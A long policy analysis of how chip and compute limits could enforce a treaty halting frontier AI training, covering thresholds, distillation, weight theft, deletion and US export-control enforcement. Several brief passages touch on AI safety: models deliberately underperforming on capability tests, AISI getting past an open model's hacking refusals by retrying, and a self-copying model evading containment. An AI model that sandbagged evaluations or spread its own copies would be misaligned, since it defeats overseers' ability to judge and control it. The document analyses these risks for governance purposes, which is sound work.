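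The EU's choice has held up better. In late 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, adjusting it according to the quality of its answers. Its mathematics scores rose with more of this training, and also with more compute used on each problem.

A more capable model doesn't always take more compute to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the company's earlier and less capable model, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used a little under 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ and less than twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model that Meta released a year earlier.

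When GPT-4 was still a leading model, the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. Defenders of thresholds could cite that pattern against critics like Hooker, but GPT-5 is an exception to it. The exception may be temporary if companies go on to combine reinforcement learning with larger pre-training runs.

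Reinforcement learning does not by itself defeat a FLOP limit, since it runs on the same chips and a rule can count it. Inference after training is a bigger problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. His rule of thumb, with each quantity measured in factors of ten, is

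effective compute = pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a user then gives it 10,000 times the normal inference compute. That is four factors of ten, each equivalent to 0.7 factors of ten in training compute, so the gain is 2.8 factors of ten, or about 630-fold. The model would perform like one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷, far above California's threshold.

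Many methods stop benefiting from more inference at some point, and Ord thinks a model of GPT-4's generation might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But companies are quickly getting better at using extra inference. In a demonstration, OpenAI's o3 model made use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The gains also vary greatly by task, and are largest where the system can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time.

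The extra compute needed for each answer also limits what a small group could do. A cluster that normally answers 10,000 questions an hour would answer only one an hour if each answer took 10,000 times the compute. That would prevent a small cluster from running thousands of expert-level AI researchers, but a criminal who needs one good answer might be willing to wait. Barnett argues that this could also help with detection, because if dangerous inference takes a lot of compute, it may only be feasible on large clusters that authorities already monitor.

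As a possible fix, Ord suggests a two-part threshold that would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and models above 10²⁴ FLOP that developers have trained to benefit from long inference. This would close some of the gap but be harder to apply, because a regulator would have to judge what the later training was for. Counting inference directly would be harder still, since the same model would be legal or illegal depending on how long someone ran it.

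Developers can also use inference to improve the next round of training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played games against itself, using a slow search through possible moves to make each choice. DeepMind trained the program to pick the same moves without the search, then repeated the process with the improved version. Ord thinks language models might improve through a similar loop, possibly very quickly. A limit on total compute would cover the loop if it counted the inference. But the draft treaty permits inference on existing models, so a developer might produce valuable training data in a monitored data centre and then use it to train a model on a small, unmonitored cluster.

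### Finding the frontier and containing a danger

Efficiency gains help the largest developers too. Pilz, Heim and Brown pointed out in 2023 that a better algorithm lets small developers reach existing capabilities for less money and lets large developers reach new ones with the budget they already have. The companies with the most compute will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first. If improvements work better at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, these companies may even extend their lead.

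A threshold near the frontier can therefore remain useful for early warning even as the compute needed for any fixed capability falls. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP turns out to be good at designing pathogens. At the rates in the table, developers with a tenth of that compute could match it seven months to two years later. A government that learned of the danger from the first developer could use that time to tighten controls on DNA synthesis or stockpile vaccines.

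The treaty is meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence, not just the leading companies. The compute needed to build it keeps falling even if those companies stop. The same compute threshold can therefore identify the leading companies correctly for years and still fail to stop someone else from building superintelligence using less compute than the threshold.

### Moving the threshold

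Regulators could lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can change the threshold in the AI Act, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. He also cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Regulators could have reason to lower or raise a reporting threshold. Lowering it lets them keep track of a given capability. But as compute gets cheaper, even a fixed threshold covers more developers, including some with few staff to handle the paperwork. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, up from three or four in early 2024, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Regulators would also have reason to raise the threshold if tests showed that the models just above it were harmless, or if society had become better at dealing with what those models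 could do.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a relative one, such as the top 5 to 10% of models released each year, ranked by an index of several measures of risk. This would give regulators a predictable amount of work and keep the rule focused on the frontier. But it would miss dangerous models that rank below the cutoff. If every new model could design a pathogen, a rule for the top 10% would not cover the other 90%.

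A ban can only lower its threshold, and it can't keep doing so for long. If training gets three times more efficient every year, the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 2 × 10²³ within 18 months to keep blocking the same capabilities. An unregistered cluster can perform that much computation in a year, so the registration threshold would have to fall as well. If it also fell threefold a year, it would go from 16 H100s to a single H100 in two and a half years. That drop would take a year and a half at a sixfold annual rate, and eight months at a 60-fold rate.

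Lowering the compute limits as algorithms improve can keep a ban working for a few more years, but each reduction makes the ban more intrusive and harder to enforce. Inspectors would eventually be looking for individual chips in offices and universities, and soon after that for gaming cards in private homes. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible at some point if algorithms kept improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

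### Testing models or regulating companies

Capability tests measure a model's dangerous abilities much more directly than training compute does. A regulator could test whether models can help with weapons, hacking or AI research, and ignore how much compute they took to train. Heim and Koessler see such tests as a complement to compute thresholds because tests also have weaknesses. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt might bring it out. Companies can choose favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. The most important weakness is that nobody can run the tests until the model is at least partly trained, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent the model from being created.

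Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. In principle, this solves the problem that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. But someone has to choose a performance test to measure the adjustment, and any weaknesses in that test also affect the measure. They recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but not yet for regulation.

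Rules could apply to companies instead of individual models. For example, a rule might cover every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, however much compute each model used. OpenAI would then have the same duties for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5. The rule would also cover small experiments, reinforcement learning and models that a company uses only internally. Few companies spend this much, and regulators know who they are, so spending may well be a better basis for reporting duties than a FLOP threshold.

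Regulating companies covers only rich, visible developers, so it would miss a secret project or a small group with a very efficient method. It makes sense if the aim is to watch the frontier, but a ban would still need limits on what everyone else can do with their chips.

### Restricting research

If falling compute requirements could undermine a ban, governments could try to slow the research that lowers them. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to do this to hold back AI for more than a few months. The draft treaty includes such restrictions, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how countries could check that others were complying. It leaves open exactly which research the restrictions would prohibit.

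Research leaves far fewer physical traces than a large training run. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the inventions behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less hardware to develop than eight H100s, or less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP of total computation. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation can do that much in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

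Engineers report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A hidden group could invent a method on eight chips without knowing whether it would work for training a frontier model. The group might then want to test it in a large data centre, where inspectors could see the code. Scher therefore recommends checking training code on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. Such checks would not stop a group that did both its research and its training in secret.

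He lists 28 measures, 23 of them for verification and five meant mainly to prevent violations or encourage compliance. They differ a lot in how soon anyone could use them:

| Readiness | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Straightforward to introduce | Whistleblower channels, interviews with researchers, ordinary intelligence gathering, signed statements from employees that no banned research is under way |
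| Similar practices exist, but inspectors would need new access or tools | Resident auditors, AI systems that review a company's code, monitoring software on work computers |
| Needs substantial research first | Classifying experiments by how they use chips, proving which data went into a model, restricting chips to approved models |

The placement of the middle group is inferred from the precedents Scher gives. The US nuclear regulator has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, for instance, and companies already use AI to look for bugs in code. But an AI reviewer would have to cope with programmers trying to deceive it, and inspectors would need proof that it had seen all the code.

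The number of people to monitor may be manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, although the figure could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who counts as relevant. He thinks making the research illegal would deter most of them, because few people want to risk prison and investors would leave. He informally guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level.

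If he is right, restrictions could help a great deal even if they were imperfectly enforced. As a crude assumption, suppose that algorithms improve in proportion to the effort that goes into them. Cutting effort to 10% would then multiply every time in the earlier table by ten, so at the sixfold rate an unregistered cluster would need 35 years to catch up instead of 3.5. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the people who carried on might include the best researchers in a well-funded state project. Nobody has evidence about how researchers would respond to a ban like this.

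AI systems that can do research would remove much of this advantage. At present a secret project needs experts as well as chips, and a government can interview a few thousand scientists, some of whom may talk. Once AI can do the experts' work, the project needs only chips in a hidden data centre and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, and harder still if models that can do research exist before an agreement begins. One measure he proposes is therefore to stop developers from creating such models, perhaps by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. But he acknowledges that researchers cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

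The restrictions would also burden people who don't want to build superintelligence. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may make a dangerous one cheaper too, and researchers often can't predict how others will use their results. The United States has classified nuclear weapons designs by default since the early Cold War, but far more people use machine learning than have ever designed nuclear weapons. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

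## What can limits on chips do about models that already exist?

Limits on training and research can only affect future models. Once a model exists, anyone with a copy of its weights can use it without a large training run. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it.

### What it takes to run a copy

Training takes so much computing power mainly because the model has to process trillions of tokens. Each token takes about six operations per parameter in training, but only about two when the finished model generates one. Many large models also use only a small part of their weights for each token, so running them takes even less computing power.

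Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the most capable open-weight model in early December 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, so generating a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The compute for the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run in the earlier example could generate about 150 trillion tokens.

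Memory is often the tighter constraint. At four bits per weight, the model takes up

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes (TB)

That fits on a portable drive but not in the memory of any single AI chip. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, software for running models, describes eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest way to run Kimi K3, the model K3.1 Pro is based on.

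The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, however much memory they have. Sixteen H100s could not hold K3.1 Pro. But 16 H200s, which count the same under the treaty, have 2,256 GB, so their owner could run the model without registering anything. Rahman's proposed memory limit of 1,280 GB would close this gap.

A patient user could get by without AI chips. Featherless, a company that sells access to open models, calculates how fast Kimi K3 could run from ordinary server memory. The computer has to read about 52 GB of weights for each token, and the memory supplies 576 GB per second, so the limit is

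576 ÷ 52 ≈ 11 tokens per second

The theoretical maximum is only about a million tokens a day, and the actual speed would be well below that. Even the maximum is too slow for many uses, but it is enough for someone who can leave a job running overnight.

Smaller models need less memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

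### Published and stolen weights

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its licence lets people modify and share the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

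Users who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, though they often don't need to. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

A developer can make a model less dangerous before releasing it. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The reduction is modest, and someone with suitable data could probably train some of the ability back in.

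Governments could ban the release of dangerous weights, but the ban would have to be in place before the weights were released and cover every country with a capable developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Weights that a company keeps private can still be stolen. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy 1.4 TB of weights in about three hours. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft would take 130 days, although compressing the weights would shorten it. A traffic limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a stolen model from spreading if only a few people had it, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had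 made another copy.

### Distillation

Distillation transfers abilities without copying the weights. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Suppose it collects 10 million answers averaging 5,000 tokens, or 50 billion tokens in total, and trains an existing model with 30 billion parameters on them. This takes

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 9 × 10²¹ FLOP

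Sixteen H100s could train a small model on a larger model's answers in about 16 days at 40% utilisation, and the draft treaty requires no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. The smaller model probably wouldn't match the larger one at everything, but it could learn a particular skill. The company that runs the larger model is better placed than a chip inspector to notice this, because it can check who its customers are and look for accounts that send a suspicious number of questions.

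In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. That month OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to the House committee on China, and in April the White House science office accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic and OpenAI based their accusations largely on their own account records, which outsiders cannot check, and both companies would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors.

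Independent tests show what the accused companies' models can do, but not how they learned it. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because a model trained on another's answers mostly learns the skills those answers demonstrate. But a developer that trained its model on little cybersecurity data would get the same result, so the test does not show how much Moonshot relied on distillation.

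### How far behind are open models?

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones roughly indicates how long a capability stays limited to a few companies. Estimates of this lag vary depending on the measure used.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks models can complete | 4.4 months |
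| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro only | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's result covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 did as well as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's higher figure from October doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because it comes from different tests.

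All these figures measure time from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind the best systems than the table shows.

If a limit on training applied only to the leading closed developers, others might catch up in about four to seven months. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years.

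A limit on everyone could last longer because it would also stop the followers, but only if it was low enough. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took about 11 times as much compute. A ban at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, while the draft treaty's ban would have stopped both.

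Defenders can use the lag to prepare. AISI wants organisations to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Four months is long enough to fix much important software, but probably too short to replace old equipment in a hospital or power station.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens, then agrees to delete it. Barnett argues that the company could not prove to a foreign government that it had done so. Developers keep many copies of a model's weights across the thousands of chips used to train it and save more copies during training, and any surviving copy would be enough to restore the model.

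Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Tamper-proof records of the training run would help, but they might miss some copies of the model. An attacker can sometimes work out what a chip is storing from physical signals such as its power use, and the developer could do this more easily than a thief because the chips are in its own building.

After a company had trained a dangerous model, authorities would have to monitor what the company ran on its chips and check that the weights did not leak. This could still fail if someone had copied the weights before monitoring began. If the weights did leak, authorities would have to monitor every cluster that could run the model, including small ones. Barnett concludes that not training dangerous models at all would be far less costly.

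His definition of a dangerous model includes models that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, or that someone could modify to do so. A regime based on this definition would have to stop training well before any model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

Governments cannot be certain a model is gone, and for a superintelligence that may be reason enough not to rely on deletion. Deleting a weaker model could still be worthwhile, because it would leave fewer copies to steal and an honest company would stop using the model. A hidden copy also does no harm until someone finds the chips to run it.

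### Limiting the number of copies

Chips limit how many copies of a model can work at once. Suppose 16 H200s run a model like K3.1 Pro at 10% of their peak speed, a deliberately low assumption because inference usually uses chips less efficiently than training. If each copy writes 50 tokens per second, the cluster can run

16 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.10 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 50 ≈ 160 copies

The same calculation gives about 25,000 copies for a hidden project with 2,500 such chips and 100,000 copies for a data centre with 10,000. The true numbers could be much lower, because each copy also needs memory for the text it is processing. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3 as a commercial service.

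Restricting large clusters could therefore greatly limit harms that need many copies. A group that wanted to automate AI research would get much less done with 160 copies than with 100,000. A criminal attacking thousands of companies would have to work more slowly, which would give the companies time to share warnings and fix the flaw being exploited.

Limits on chips do little against harms that require only one successful attempt. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. No plausible limit on chips would prevent someone from buying that much computing power. A small cluster could also produce fewer but better answers by running the model longer on each one.

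Competition for chips may somewhat limit large-scale misuse even without new rules. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates that the number of tokens the world can generate grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Someone who wanted to run a hundred thousand copies of a model would have to outbid legitimate customers. But a rich company or a state could afford to, and as supply grows, the same share of the world's chips can run more copies every year.

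To enforce a limit on inference, authorities would need the chip register and the customer checks that cloud companies already partly carry out. They would also need some form of workload verification, either to detect forbidden uses or to confirm that chips run only approved models. If small clusters also needed monitoring, this would burden universities and ordinary businesses, most of which would never have used a dangerous model.

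A model that could copy itself to new computers without human help would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and he thinks even these might fail. Hardware would still limit such a model, because every new copy would need enough memory to run. A model that needed eight B300 chips could run on far fewer computers than one that fit on a gaming card.

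The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models because its supporters do not consider them catastrophically dangerous. That judgement dates from 2025 and early 2026, and it has to be made again for each new generation of models. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. If developers publish open-weight models with similar abilities before governments reach an agreement, the treaty could limit how many copies people run on large clusters, but it could not undo the release of the weights.

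## What does political will leave unsolved?

A government that wants strict limits on chips may still lack the inspectors to enforce them, or may lose interest before the limits take effect. The best evidence comes from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which has enforced controls on AI chips for four years.

### Inspectors and licences

The bureau enforces US controls on all kinds of goods with both civilian and military uses, and AI chips are a small part of its work. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), Peters, the official in charge of enforcement, told Congress that his unit had $87 million in fiscal year 2025. The administration asked for a 123% increase for 2026, but the unit got a 40% increase, to $122 million.

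Kessler, the head of the bureau, said in July that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The unit had 299 positions, and the bureau had 25 enforcement officials abroad, up from 12 a year earlier according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). For 2027 the administration has requested $301 million for enforcement, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. It wants $450 million for the whole bureau, up from $235 million in 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. A Senate committee's bill would provide $414 million.

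The Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These are visits to confirm that goods went to the right buyer for the right purpose, and all but 54 took place after shipment. Officers abroad made about 88% of them. If there were 12 officers all year, each made an average of roughly 135 checks. At that pace, 65 officers could make almost 8,800 checks a year and would need about 28 years to visit the 250,000 clusters that might exist just above the draft treaty's registration limit.

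A government that wanted such a regime could afford a much larger force. Visiting every cluster once a year would take about 5,000 teams. At four people per team and the $450,000 per position implied by the bureau's 2027 request, they would cost $9 billion a year. The same Senate bill would give the FBI $11.5 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

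Hiring and training 20,000 people would be harder than paying them. The bureau grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, the US government's auditor. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that the bureau had not planned its long-term staffing since 2016, partly because officials could not predict their budgets.

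The bureau is also slow to issue licences. It took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023. The average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the bureau's current leaders took office, although Elizabeth Warren blames them for the delays in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), where she is the senior Democrat. The average also probably understates the problem, because it leaves out applications that are still being processed. Some companies surveyed by the US-China Business Council (2026), whose members want to export more, had been waiting for one to two years.

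Delays like these would be much more disruptive under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which requires prior approval even for runs that take three days or less on 10,000 H100s. A 62-day wait for permission would last about 20 times as long as the largest permitted run.

The European Commission's AI Office has an easier job because most of the developers it regulates want to sell in Europe, so it doesn't have to track them down abroad. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating models and seeking fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it needs people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and AI companies compete for the same people. It has had these powers for only a few months, so there isn't yet much evidence of how well they work.

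### Who gains from looking away?

The people best placed to notice a diverted chip often lose money by reporting it. A seller loses a customer, and an employee may lose a job. Yet enforcement relies on sellers' own staff for many checks, as in the Super Micro case and under the new rule on remote access.

Fines are supposed to correct this. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and Peters told Congress that this is too low to deter violators. The reseller in Epoch AI's study who sold about $50 million worth of servers for $103 million shows what he means. The profit before other costs was $53 million, and a fine of twice the sale price would be $206 million. Leaving prison aside, the deal makes money on average if the chance of paying the fine is below

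53 ÷ 206 ≈ 26%

Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diversion. The chance that a smuggler pays a fine is lower still, since a shell company can close before anyone collects it. Higher fines would do more to deter companies with assets in the United States. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security fined the toolmaker Applied Materials $252 million, the legal maximum, for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment. Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

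The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward whistleblowers with 10 to 30% of the fines the government collects. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would also forbid employers from retaliating against them and give the bureau 60 days to open an investigation into a credible report. The maximum fine on the reseller in the example would yield a reward of $21 million to $62 million, but a warehouse worker who exposed a shell company with no money might get nothing.

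The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have cleared three chip bills for the annual defence bill, but this one is not among them. The bureau would also need more staff to handle the reports, because its agents already have more leads than they can follow, according to Kessler.

Sometimes inspectors find something and nobody acts on it. A former Commerce employee told CBS News that the department's officers had found suspicious activity at sites in South-East Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, but that "nothing happened". CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* relies on four former officials who declined to be named. Hiring more inspectors would not have solved the problem they describe.

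### How long does a gap stay open?

The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States has come to a worldwide system for allocating chips. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, sorting more than 100 countries into tiers with different restrictions. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The replacement came 18 months later, in November 2026, and formally rescinded the old rule.

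The department dropped the Diffusion Rule without a replacement ready, though there were good reasons to object to the rule. Chipmakers and many of the affected countries argued that it would push buyers towards China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission disliked that the rule put some EU members in a lower tier.

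The gap allowed licence-free sales to South-East Asian companies and may also have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Asia Times reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote on social media that it might also have let Chinese companies get AI chips made at TSMC. One industry source put the number of chips involved in the hundreds of thousands, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

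On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance that companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever their subsidiaries were. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this requirement had existed since 2023. If so, the purchases were violations that the bureau had failed to stop, but if McGuire is right, they were legal. Either way, the department took a year to tell sellers clearly that they had to stop.

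The table compares four delays in US chip policy. The last column shows how much the world's AI compute grows in the same length of time if it doubles every nine months.

| Problem | Began | US response | Delay | Growth in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's near-equivalents of banned chips | Late 2022 | October 2023 | About 1 year | 2.5-fold |
| Purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | May 2025 | May 2026 | 1 year | 2.5-fold |
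| Licence-free sales to South-East Asia | May 2025 | November 2026 | 18 months | 4-fold |
| Suspicions about Megaspeed | Late 2024 | November 2026 | About 2 years | 6-fold |

Governments can loosen a rule much faster. In September 2025 the bureau extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to companies partly owned by those already on it. About six weeks later, it suspended the change for a year. A treaty might need to lower its compute thresholds every year or two as algorithms improve, and two governments would have to agree each time.

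### Whose will?

The government departments involved in these debates want different things. The bureau's enforcement arm had been looking into Megaspeed since late 2024, according to *Who watches over Nvidia's chips?*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. The article cites an Axios report that President Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion at least three times. The secretaries of state and the Treasury supported a crackdown, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that it would start a trade war.

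The Commerce Department replies that it follows the president's lead on China, and it reportedly paused its investigation at the Justice Department's request. That request would be a sensible reason for not blacklisting Megaspeed, because listing a company can alert it to a criminal investigation. But it doesn't explain why the department, which added 465 entries to the Entity List in 2023, added none for 13 months from October 2025. Warren cites a Reuters report that the government held back from listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

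The deadlock broke after a scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US agencies had investigated as a possible Chinese spy. China denies the allegation, and US intelligence is reportedly not certain of it. Within days the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the first policy response to the scandal. According to the announcement quoted by WilmerHale, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed at about the same time.

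The scandal sped up policies that had already been proposed. Mint's *The Jensen Huang saga has reinvigorated Washington’s China hawks* reports that officials advanced proposals that had been "languishing", and quotes a former Biden official who calls the affair "an accelerant". So it helps to draft rules before there is political support for them. But a regime meant to prevent a catastrophe cannot rely on a scandal occurring whenever its rules need updating.

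Officials also disagree about what the controls are for. Tang and Tran think US policy has never settled whether it aims to cap China's capabilities, slow their growth, or merely influence how they develop. In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper and called the smuggled Nvidia H100 and H200 chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". Kellerman recounts in *Economic Statecraft on Chaos Mode* that a few hours later Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. A treaty that banned training above a fixed limit would at least have a clearer aim.

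### Will it last?

Companies with a lot to lose will keep lobbying after a rule passes. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required sellers to offer AI chips to US customers before exporting them. The White House backed the campaign, and Congress removed the measure from that year's defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

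Dependence on AI gives governments their own reasons to hesitate. The US government's share of H200 sales to China gives it a financial interest in exports it may need to stop. Investors' reactions also matter. In *Jensen Returns*, a podcast discussion hosted by Schneider, the guests attributed Huang's quick return partly to a fall in share prices, though they were guessing at the government's motives. A ban on large training runs would reduce AI companies' value far more than one executive's departure. The more pensions and tax revenue depend on those companies, the more a ban would cost.

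China can also put pressure on the United States. After China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, the Trump administration delayed or softened measures that might antagonise Beijing, according to Mint. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. They could use it to discuss a treaty, but agreeing to talk does not oblige either side to limit training or admit inspectors.

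Congress could make controls last longer by writing them into law. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills cleared for the defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. An earlier House version passed committee 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from the White House's AI adviser. That version would also have let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

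Both powers are weaker than they sound. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the minimum ban would expire in mid-2028, before the next president takes office, so it would bind Trump more than his successors. A president can also veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds majorities in both houses to stop a licence the president wanted to grant. According to the discussion hosted by Schneider, the Act would also do nothing about smuggling.

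A treaty would be harder to abandon than a regulation, but presidents have abandoned treaties too. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after more than 30 years. If a ban on AI training collapsed, developers could resume with whatever chips and algorithms people had accumulated in the meantime.

### Countries that stay out

A country that doesn't join a ban could host the training that members forbid. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024), by Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, names France, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries that might hesitate to join because they are building AI industries of their own. France's AI Commission complained that the 2023 US executive order would reinforce American dominance, although the order mainly asked companies for reports.

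Threatening to withhold chips from a country works only if it cannot buy them elsewhere. Critics of the Diffusion Rule said that buyers would turn to China. This objection would be much weaker if China belonged to the coalition and also refused to sell. The coalition would still have to resist making exceptions for friends. According to Warren's letter, the bureau gave the Emirati company G42 licence-free access to advanced chips in July 2026 despite concerns about diversion to China.

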